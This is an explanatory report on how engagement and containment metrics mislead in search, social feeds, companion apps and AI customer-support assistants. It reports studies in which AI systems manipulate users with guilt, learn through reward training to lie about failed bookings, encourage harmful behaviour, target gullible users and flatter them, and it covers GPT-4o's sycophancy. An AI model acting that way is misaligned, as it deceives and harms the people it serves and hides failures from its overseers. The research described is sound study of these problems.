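The containment rate counts a customer who leaves as a success. Search engines and social media feeds have more often counted continued use as success, which has caused similar trouble because people also keep using a product when it is failing them. The companies that run them can experiment on millions of people, so some of the evidence is stronger than any available for support assistants.

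### The Bing bug

A bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave some users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set long-term goals for its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so by those measures the bug looked like a great success.

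People searched more because the first results hadn't helped. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads were now more relevant than the results. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these short-term measures matched Bing's long-term goals, Microsoft would make its results worse on purpose.

To find a better measure, they split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

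A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't show which version is better in an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each one. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a rise can mean that people are struggling, and a fall can mean that they found the answer sooner or gave up. Kohavi and colleagues would want this number to fall only if people still completed their tasks, which is hard to observe. They therefore chose sessions per user as the key measure, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

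In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug raises queries per session to 2.2 and annoys people enough that they cut back to 9.5 sessions each. Total queries rise 4.5% to 20,900, which looks like growth, but sessions per user fall 5%.

Sessions per user can mislead too. Someone who gives up on a search and tries it again an hour later starts a new session, so some return visits result from failed searches.

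### Good abandonment

"Abandonment" has a broader meaning in search research than it does for support assistants. A person abandons a query by not clicking on any result, whether or not they found what they wanted. For years, search researchers mostly treated this as a bad sign. But a results page can show the weather or an exchange rate directly, and someone who reads it there has no reason to click. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called this good abandonment in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*.

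The three researchers, who worked at Google, randomly sampled queries that had no click and no further query within 24 hours. They took 400 phone queries and 400 computer queries from each of the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each type from China. They read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it without a click. They decided that it could for "1 USD in GBP" but not for "free ringtones", because the person presumably wanted to download something.

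| Abandoned queries that a results page could have answered | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper limits because they include queries that Google's page did not answer, such as one asking for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport. When Li and colleagues checked the pages, they judged that Google had clearly or possibly answered 70% of the answerable queries from phones and 56% of those from computers. Their estimate of likely good abandonment in the United States, as reported in a later paper, was 36% of abandoned queries on phones and 14.3% on computers.

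So treating every abandoned query as a failure was a mistake, though a smaller one than treating them all as successes would have been. The estimates depend on the researchers' guesses about what users wanted, as they acknowledge. One of the researchers searched for "iupui" while watching a basketball game, learned from the results page which university the letters stood for, and put the phone away. The researchers would have classified that query as needing a click.

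### Telling good abandonment from bad

For *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues asked sixty people to do five small tasks on their phones, such as converting a measurement or finding a sports score, and to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 counted as satisfied. If a satisfied person had needed several queries, only the last one was labelled satisfied. Of the 461 abandoned queries, 148 were labelled satisfied.

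For a larger test, the researchers took queries from a digital assistant's logs and paid crowd workers to judge whether each person had been satisfied. The workers saw the query, a screenshot of the results, and the queries before and after it. The first two judges agreed on 73% of the queries, so even people who saw the results often couldn't tell whether the person had been satisfied.

The researchers then trained a program to predict the labels, and compared it with simple rules.

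| How the abandoned queries are classified | Correct, user study | Correct, crowd-judged logs |
|---|---|---|
| All dissatisfied | 68% | 55% |
| Satisfied unless the person searched again | 61% | 53% |
| Program using queries and session history | 73% | 64% |
| Program using gestures and reading time | 70% | 64% |
| Program using both | 75% | 68% |

The rule in the second row closely resembles Intercom's assumed resolution, which counts silence after an answer as success. The rule did worse than assuming that nobody was satisfied. Of the queries it classified as satisfied, only 45% in the user study and 49% in the logs were labeled satisfied.

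The best program is a modest improvement. When it classified a query as satisfied, it was right 59% of the time in the user study and 63% in the logs. Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) add in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* that earlier studies had made such predictions only offline, so these scores don't show how well the method would judge a live change to a search engine.

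Rewording the query was the strongest sign of dissatisfaction in the user study, partly because of how the researchers had assigned the labels. Swiping around the page was a weaker sign. Total time on the page was not significantly related to satisfaction, but satisfied people tended to spend longer with a direct answer in view. In the crowd-judged logs, time spent on the ordinary results was associated with dissatisfaction. The researchers estimated reading time by multiplying how long each view was on the screen by the share of the view that the answer filled, so an answer that filled half the screen for six seconds counted as three seconds of reading.

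Williams and colleagues left out some signals on purpose, even though adding them raised accuracy to 78% and 70%. They preferred signals that came mainly from the user's behaviour and were harder for the search engine to influence. People who saw a weather box, for example, might be satisfied more often than others, but a search engine judged by a program that had learned this could raise its score by showing weather boxes to everyone.

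### Why longer sessions can be worth less

Social media feeds rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can harm users even if a platform's only aim is to please them. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may think the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

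In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. The impulsive side moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective side gets a say only when the impulsive side isn't hooked. It also decides whether to visit at all. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective side is still interested.
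- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side wants to continue.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, which the authors call "moreishness".

For a while the user gains v − W from each item. Then the reflective side has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive side, losing W each time. On average:

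items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table uses invented values of v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and changes only p.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because the user stays away | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, visits double in length while their value to the user falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the longest visits are always worth exactly zero to the user. If the platform makes the content any more moreish, the user quits "cold turkey", after a long period in which every change seemed to be working.

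A higher q also lengthens visits, and in that case the user benefits. Some content is both more tempting and more valuable, so engagement and value rise together up to a point. The platform can't tell from session length alone whether a longer visit was good for the user.

The model also suggests a limit to Bing's solution. The user in the table keeps coming back at p = 0.8, when a visit has lost four-fifths of its value, so a measure of return visits would not reveal the loss. On a real platform users differ, and some would leave earlier, which would give a warning. But the model assumes that people correctly predict a visit's value, and real users may return even when they later regret it.

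### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US users through an online crowd-work site. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then mixed the two sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see others like it.

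In the version published in 2025, people rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). They rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

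The gap is small overall, and for non-political tweets engagement may be a reasonable guide. Asking people what they want has drawbacks too. In the study, ranking each person's tweets by stated preference made the selection less angry and less partisan, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. The ranking drew on only about 20 tweets per person, so a platform with millions might get a different result.

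A newer study found a larger mismatch by comparing posts with users' general values, such as caring and tradition. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 US users of X in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed. The values in posts from accounts that users followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own values. Among those posts, the values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15, so it tended to promote values that users said they cared about less.

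Replies may be part of the reason. Posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well. Posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to argue. According to the code Twitter released in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This explanation is tentative because the study recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies with value labels, from 149 people, and few of them were replies. But it fits the wider pattern, since an angry reply counts as engagement just as a friendly one does.

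### What the platforms' own tests found

Platforms have tried to correct for this with quality ratings and surveys. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and on published and leaked documents. In two of its examples, the short-term result was misleading.

Facebook used fewer of its quality measures, such as those against clickbait, when ranking posts for one random group of users. After a month, this group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active than they were. YouTube showed fewer videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and grown after three months. Experiments that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for only one or two weeks,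 so each company could easily have made the wrong choice.

Surveys measure satisfaction more directly. A platform asks a random sample of users about a post they have just seen, then trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. The predictions can be weak, and one platform said they typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers. Several platforms said that at least one such model was related to whether people keep using the service long term, but in early 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

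Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers of Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, rate how well a video matches their interests. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as matching, only 48.3% did, according to the survey. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking system increased high ratings by 5.4% and cut low ratings by 6.84%. Meta says that retention also improved, but gives no figure.

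*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, compared three survey questions by how much each improved predictions of whether a person would come back the next day. Without any survey answers, the predictions were right 78% of the time. Adding answers about whether a video matched the person's interests or was worth their time made no significant difference. Adding answers about how likely they were to return for similar posts raised accuracy to 83%.

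They then ranked videos for 14 days using predicted answers to the question about returning. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large as the increase. Complaints fell much more clearly, with "not interested" responses down by about 2.6%.

People who say they will return are, unsurprisingly, more likely to do so, but this doesn't show that returning is good for them. A user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would truthfully say they were "very likely" to return while getting almost nothing from each visit. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only short-term returns and do not establish longer-run value for users. The questions about interests and time were worse at predicting the next day's visit, but they may still be better measures of whether people were satisfied.

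### Assistants rewarded for keeping people

An assistant's maker can have the same incentive as a recommender feed's operator, which is to keep people using the product. Companion apps offer an AI character to talk to as a friend or partner, and their companies benefit when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. About four in ten responses included attempts to keep the user from leaving, such as a guilt-inducing remark or a hint about something the user would miss.

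In the researchers' experiments, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, not enjoyment. Some people stayed to object to being held back, much as some people on X may reply to argue. The tactics also made participants more inclined to quit the app, so a company that counted only messages could miss the damage, as Bing could have by counting only queries. As with a tiring cancellation process, no one can tell from the replies alone whether a company planned them.

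The companion app's metric counts staying as a sign of satisfaction, while the support assistant's counts leaving as one. Both are mistakes, because users stay or leave for several reasons.

| What the system records | If the person is satisfied | If the person isn't |
|---|---|---|
| More searches | They have more questions | The first results were useless |
| No click on the results | The page answered the question | They gave up |
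| A long session in a feed | They are enjoying it | They can't stop |
| More messages after a goodbye | They want to keep talking | They feel guilty or annoyed |
| A support chat that ends without a human | The problem is solved | They gave up |

Rewarding support assistants for long conversations instead wouldn't help, because they would then have a reason to drag them out.

### What applies to support assistants

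Longer experiments would be as useful in customer support as they were at YouTube. A company that hid the button for reaching a human could see containment rise within days, but the customers it drove away might not cancel for months. To measure that loss, the company could leave the button visible for a random group of customers and compare the two groups' cancellation rates a few months later.

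Bing's preferred measure, sessions per user, is harder to apply to customer support. More sessions per user are usually a good sign for a search engine, but in support they may be repeat contacts about an unsolved problem, so the measure is useful only if the company can separate old problems from new ones.

The measure also depends on competition. Kohavi and colleagues expect dissatisfied searchers to switch to another search engine, but only one agency provides US Social Security benefits. People may have to keep calling its phone line however bad the service is, so steady use would be weak evidence that they are satisfied. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of a bank or phone company that is hard to leave.

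Random surveys are more promising. Meta's researchers surveyed people even after videos they had skipped, so they also heard from people who disliked what they saw. The Social Security Administration, by contrast, surveyed only callers who had reached an employee. But Meta can ask people while they are still scrolling, whereas a company has to contact support customers again after they close the chat, and the most worn-down customers may be the least willing to answer.

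Kleinberg and colleagues' model applies less directly, because few people are tempted to use a billing chatbot for longer than they need to. The problem for a support customer is usually hassle, as in Dukes and Zhu's model.

The accuracy figures for good abandonment don't carry over either, since they come from short factual searches on phones about ten years ago, but the choice of signals does carry over. Williams and colleagues ignored the weather box because a search engine could use it to raise its score. A program that estimates which silent customers were satisfied should ignore a chatbot's closing question for the same reason. This is even more important if the company also trains the chatbot on the estimates, because the chatbot could then learn such shortcuts without anyone intending it.

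## Training an assistant to avoid transfers

A company that judges an assistant by a metric will usually also improve it by keeping the versions that score well on that metric. If the metric is containment, this can favour versions that wear people down. As in the test of two cancellation pages, this can happen without anyone planning it, and the assistant doesn't need to have that aim either.

### From a metric to a training signal

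In the simplest method, a manager compares two scripts and keeps the one with the higher containment rate. An A/B test is more reliable because software assigns each conversation to one of the two versions at random, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the change in script. In prompt tuning, engineers edit the written instructions that a language model follows, measure the containment rate and keep the edits that raise it.

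In reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A team choosing between two scripts can reject one that is obviously obstructive, but reinforcement learning can automatically try a huge number of small variations that nobody reads.

A metric can also steer a model without retraining. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tests a customer service agent that sees a record of how often each action has led to a satisfaction score of 90 or more. Refunds succeeded 99.5% of the time, and explaining the policy only 2%. When a customer asks what the exchange policy is, the record favours a refund that nobody requested. If success meant containment, the same kind of record would show a 0% success rate for transfers.

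### Phone systems that chose between scripts

Companies were automating this selection before today's language models existed. Around 2010, SpeechCycle, a New York company whose phone systems helped cable customers fix their television or internet, introduced a method called Contender. *One Year of Contender* (Suendermann and Pieraccini, 2012) reports that the method had run in 233 places in the company's phone scripts and handled 39 million calls.

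A Contender is a point in the script where calls split at random between alternatives, such as different wordings of a question or different lengths of time to wait for a reply. Software keeps estimating how likely each alternative is to be the best, and sends more calls to the likely winners. A few calls still go to the apparent losers, in case the callers or their problems change. To decide which alternative is best, the software uses this reward:

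R = T_A × A − T

A is the automation rate, T is the average length of a call, and T_A is a trade-off factor based on agents' pay and the cost of running the phone system. The two researchers introduced the formula in 2010 with Jackson Liscombe. They explain that the people paying for such systems often insisted on a metric tied directly to savings.

Suendermann and Pieraccini leave hang-ups out of the formula and list them as a separate metric, along with requests for an agent. They define the automation rate as the share of calls that satisfied the caller's reason for calling, which should exclude anyone who gave up. But they do not explain how the software classified a call when the caller hung up halfway through, which matters a great deal. The table uses an invented T_A of 10 minutes.

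| Invented example | Recorded as | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The system fixes the problem in 6 minutes | Automated | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| The system fails and transfers the caller after 6 minutes | Not automated | −6 |
| The caller gives up after 1 minute | Not automated | −1 |
| The caller gives up after 1 minute | Automated | 10 − 1 = 9 |

If the software records hang-ups as not automated, this reward is safer than a containment rate. A hang-up earns no more than a transfer at the same moment, and every extra question lowers the score by making the call longer. The remaining flaw is that a caller who gives up early lowers the score less than one whom the system tries hard to help and then transfers. If the software records hang-ups as automated, a caller who gives up after a minute earns the system more than twice as much reward as one whose problem it solves.

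The ten most effective Contenders added about 100,000 automated calls a month. This is probably an upper limit, because the researchers estimated the gains by comparing the best alternative with the worst. One of the largest gains, up to about 32,000 calls a month, came from a Contender labelled "opt in". It presumably tested ways of getting callers to accept automated help, much like opt-out retention.

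The group had also related its technical metrics to Caller Experience, a subjective measure of how callers felt, in *A Handsome Set of Metrics to Measure Utterance Classification Performance* (Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues, 2009). The reward in the formula does not include Caller Experience.

### When delaying a transfer pays

An invented example shows how rewarding containment can favour delay. An assistant earns 1 point for a contained conversation and 0 for a transfer. Some users have problems it can't solve, and they ask for a human. Each time they ask, the assistant can transfer them or ask another question, and 30% of the remaining users leave at each question. Human agents solve 90% of the problems that reach them.

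share contained after n questions = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

| Questions before the transfer | Users contained | Average points | Users helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 63% |
| 2 | 51% | 0.51 | 44.1% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 0.657 | 30.9% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 0.972 | 2.5% |

When the assistant asks three questions, almost two-thirds of these users never reach a human agent, and the questions don't solve their problems. In practice, questions are sometimes useful, since an order number can save the human agent time or show that the assistant could help after all. But the assistant earns the same points whether or not a question is useful.

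The assistant could learn this strategy without planning it. At first it might transfer nearly everyone immediately, but a language model's responses vary, so it would occasionally ask for an order number instead. Those conversations would average 0.3 points instead of 0, so training would make the question more common. The same process would then favour asking a second question.

The obvious remedy is a penalty. Suppose the company detects a share d of the abandonments and subtracts c points for each one it detects:

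average points for an abandonment = 1 − d × c

Delay stops raising the assistant's expected reward only when d × c reaches 1. If the company detects half of the abandonments, the penalty has to be 2 points, twice the reward for containment. If it detects a tenth, the penalty has to be 10 points. Taking back the point is a penalty of 1, which is enough only if the company detects every abandonment. Intercom's deduction for reopened chats has this weakness.

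A very large penalty causes a different problem if the company sometimes mistakes a satisfied user for one who gave up. If this happens to a share f of the users the assistant helps, solving a problem earns an average of 1 − f × c points. Once f × c passes 1, the assistant does better by transferring everyone, including people it could have helped. The penalty must therefore be at least 1/d but less than 1/f. The text classifier that Castellanos and colleagues built for chat queues caught 85% of silent abandonments and wrongly flagged 24% of served customers. With those error rates, any penalty between about 1.2 and 4.2 would work.

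The company could also give points for transfers. If a transfer earns t points, delay stops raising the assistant's score when d × c reaches 1 − t. With half of the abandonments detected and half a point for each transfer, a penalty of 1 is enough. This takes more of the agents' time, because the assistant has less reason to attempt problems it might not be able to solve.

### Training on ratings from simulated users

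Researchers have tested what happens when a language model learns from feedback that users can get wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. (The lead author, Marcus Williams, is not the Williams of the search study.) Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights anyone can download, and which its maker had already trained to be safe. The training worked like this:

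1. The model responds to simulated users in thousands of different situations.
2. Another language model plays the users and rates the responses. Especially good ratings become a thumbs-up and especially bad ones a thumbs-down.
3. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes responses like the thumbs-up ones more likely and responses like the thumbs-down ones less likely.
4. The new model goes back to step 1, and the process repeats until the ratings stop rising.

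The researchers built four settings in which a harmful response could earn a better rating than a good one.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for something harmful, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this | Lie that it worked, discourage the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
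| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned them too. Williams and colleagues argue that imperfect feedback causes the behaviours, so changing the training method would not remove the problem. A variant of a different method gave similar results.

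The booking setting is the closest to customer support. When the model carried on as if the tool had not failed, it sometimes asked the user for more information, as the assistant in the invented example does when it can't fulfil a request. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, much as a transfer earns nothing under a containment reward.

In the therapy setting, the researchers also tried making only some users exploitable, with descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions did not explicitly call the user gullible.

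This kind of targeting would defeat the penalty in the invented example. Suppose half of the people who give up on the assistant later phone the company, which can then detect that they gave up, and the other half never get in touch again. On average d is 0.5, so a penalty of 2 should remove the gain from delaying. But if the assistant can tell the two groups apart, perhaps from how they write, it can delay only the people who won't phone. For them d is 0, so no penalty, however large, would remove the gain.

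### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety training made up as much as 75% of the data. But it did improve the models' results on standard safety tests, which is arguably worse than having no effect. Even the models with no extra safety training often showed few problems on tests for flattery and toxic language.

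They then had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, reject harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A support company that penalised only false claims of success might likewise get an assistant that persuades customers their problem isn't worth pursuing.

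Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning privately, it nearly always justified the harmful response as good for the user, and that reasoning may not reflect what produced the response. A support assistant could similarly justify each extra question as a way to help the customer faster, so a company would learn more by counting how many people leave after each question.

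The experiments involved no real people, and the researchers call the advice setting unrealistic. They defend the other results partly by pointing out that a small minority of exploitable users is enough to produce them. The conversations had only one or two turns, whereas wearing people down usually takes longer. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiments therefore show that models can learn to deceive and discourage users, but not that they can learn to wear them down.

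### Sales, votes and flattery

In a later experiment, reported in *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models in simulated markets, elections and social media, rewarding them for success with an audience.

| Setting | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
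| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These problems appeared even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The increases are relative, so disinformation almost tripled in the last row but could still be uncommon. The result suggests that adding "transfer anyone who asks" to a support assistant's instructions might not be enough if training rewards it for doing something else.

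The best evidence from a real product is about flattery. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

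OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It called this an early assessment, and the ratings may be only part of the cause.

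Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because automated evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. A support company could adopt the same rule by having staff try to reach a human through each new version of its assistant, and taking their frustration seriously even if containment has risen.

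### The closest published case

There appears to be no published case of a language model trained directly on containment, deflection or assumed resolutions. The claim that such training would make a support assistant delay people is therefore an inference from these experiments. It is a reasonable one, since many companies already choose between versions by these metrics.

Intercom comes closest to training an assistant to avoid transfers. Its *Announcing Fin Apex* (March 2026) introduced a custom model that writes Fin's answers in nearly all English chats and emails. One large gaming client's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%, though the announcement does not separate confirmed resolutions from assumed ones. VentureBeat reported that Intercom had trained the model with reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes".

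Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, gave more detail on the podcast Chain of Thought a month before the launch. Intercom built a "resolution model" that predicts whether an answer would resolve a customer's question, and uses its predictions as one part of the reward. The reward also depends on the answer's length, its use of bullet points and other language models' assessments. When asked whether this training used customers' responses, Reid said "not directly", because the training happens offline. But the resolution model is meant to imitate the signal from real customers, and it is unclear whether that signal includes silence. If it does, Fin's training indirectly rewards some abandonments.

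Doyle (2025), in *AI model training and fine-tuning*, says that Intercom trains on customers' conversations with Fin but not on their conversations with human agents. This protects privacy, but the training data may therefore omit what a customer still needed after reaching a person.

### Intercom's experiment with delay

*Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) describes an Intercom experiment that made Fin wait an extra 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds before answering in a randomly chosen 10% of conversations with real customers. The delays stayed within Fin's normal range, so customers would not notice anything unusual.

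The resolution rate rose by up to two percentage points. As the team had expected, most of the increase came from assumed resolutions, because more people left during the wait. But confirmed resolutions also rose by about 0.4 points with the longer delays, and negative feedback did not increase. Two further experiments had similar results. Tabacof suggests that people value an answer more when it seems to have taken effort.

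It isn't clear that the delay made customers worse off overall, but the result shows that choosing versions by resolution rate can favour a slower assistant. This bias had probably affected Intercom's decisions already. An earlier change that greatly reduced Fin's waiting time needed several attempts because it kept hurting the metrics, and the team blamed the quality of the new prompt. Tabacof now thinks the speed itself was part of the cause. Intercom decided to keep making Fin faster anyway, and now corrects for speed when it compares versions.

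On the podcast The Experimentation Edge, Tabacof named Goodhart's law as a danger and said that Intercom checks customer satisfaction and positive feedback to make sure that a higher resolution rate isn't just more deflection. Reid described a similar check on Chain of Thought, intended to avoid building "a deflection machine". When a new version raises assumed resolutions, confirmed ones must not fall, and the ratio between the two should stay roughly constant.

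The ratio is the more useful half of this check. In the earlier invented example, the assistant resolves 450 of 1,000 conversations and 300 people abandon it. Suppose a third of the people it helps say so, while the rest of them and the 300 who abandon it leave silently after an answer. That gives 150 confirmed resolutions and 600 assumed ones, a ratio of 4 to 1. Hiding the button for reaching a human adds 100 silent abandonments, which leaves the 150 confirmations unchanged but raises the ratio to about 4.7. If the company improves the assistant instead, the ratio drops to about 3.6.

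Even confirmed resolutions can be misleading. In another experiment Tabacof described, giving Fin more of the conversation history made it more helpful but also more likely to make false promises. Intercom changed the prompt, which removed the false promises and kept most of the benefit. Without that fix, a customer who believed such a promise might have thanked Fin and left, like the simulated users who gave good ratings for bookings that didn't exist.

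### Rewards that leave containment out

A company can train an assistant without rewarding it for keeping people away from humans, as other published support systems show. The reward in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) includes a point for using the right format and penalties for invented facts and excessive length. None of these scores a transfer lower than an abandonment, but an answer can avoid both penalties and still not help the user.

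*Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation, Robust Noise Reduction* (2026) describes a model that drafts replies to technical support requests. The researchers measured the share of its replies that engineers would accept on 1,000 past requests, and training raised that share from 32.8% to 46.6%. A customer's silence can't raise it, because an engineer has to approve each reply. The engineer may still misjudge whether the reply solved the problem, and paying engineers to read replies costs much more than counting closed chats.

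A third approach is to limit which decisions the model makes. The system in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) automates as many steps as it can but passes uncertain ones to a human. Staff can also keep control of the final step in each case until the model has proved reliable at deciding when the work is finished. According to Fin's description of its models, Intercom uses one model to write answers and another to decide whether to transfer the customer. The second model cites the client's own rules, but the answering model can also decide that a question needs a human. Separating the models protects customers only if the company does not select the transfer model by its effect on containment.

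## Testing assistants on simulated users who can give up

Before an assistant serves real customers, a company can test it on simulated ones to see whether it wears people down. AI researchers already use simulated customers to test customer service assistants, but in the best-known tests these customers can't give up.

### How τ-bench works

The most widely used of these tests is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), from Sierra, a company that builds customer service assistants. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, set it in an imaginary online shop and an imaginary airline. Each has four parts:

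- a database, which for the shop contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders
- tools, which are commands for looking things up or changing them, such as returning an item
- a written policy, under which, for example, the shop exchanges only items it has already delivered
- a customer played by a language model, with private instructions about who they are and what they want

One simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, Davis wants the one that saves more money and wants to know how much each would save. The assistant passes only if its sole change to the database is returning the bottle and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

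Yao and colleagues also measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k successes divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

An assistant that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^2 of 54% (15 ÷ 28). In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop's tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

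This scoring mostly avoids counting silence as success, because it depends on whether the shop has returned the bottle, whatever Davis types at the end. But in some tasks the assistant should refuse, such as when a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a program that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop's. A test can prevent this by also requiring the assistant to tell the customer the decision.

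### When a transfer is the right result

In the successor, τ²-bench, the policy allows a transfer "if and only if" the assistant can't handle the request itself. An unnecessary transfer usually fails the test, because the change the customer needed is missing from the database.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose simulated customers have tools of their own. They can turn off airplane mode or reinsert a SIM card, and the test checks whether the phone works afterward. Some problems need a transfer to a human, such as a SIM card locked after too many wrong codes. Barres and colleagues report results for these tasks separately.

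In those tasks the database may look the same whether the assistant transfers the customer or keeps asking questions, so the test has to check for the transfer itself. τ²-bench can optionally check whether particular actions took place, but not how many messages came before them, so an assistant that transfers the customer after 25 messages can score as well as one that does it after three.

### Scores in 2026

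Assistants have improved quickly on these tests.

| Test | Best score at launch | Best score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, phone company | About 50% (June 2025) | 99.1% |
| τ³-bench, banking | About 25% (March 2026) | 51.3% |

The 2026 figures come from *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* and *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, two pages by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The phone company test is now too easy to separate the best assistants. The banking test is harder because the assistant has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the best model at launch scored only 40% even when it received exactly the documents it needed.

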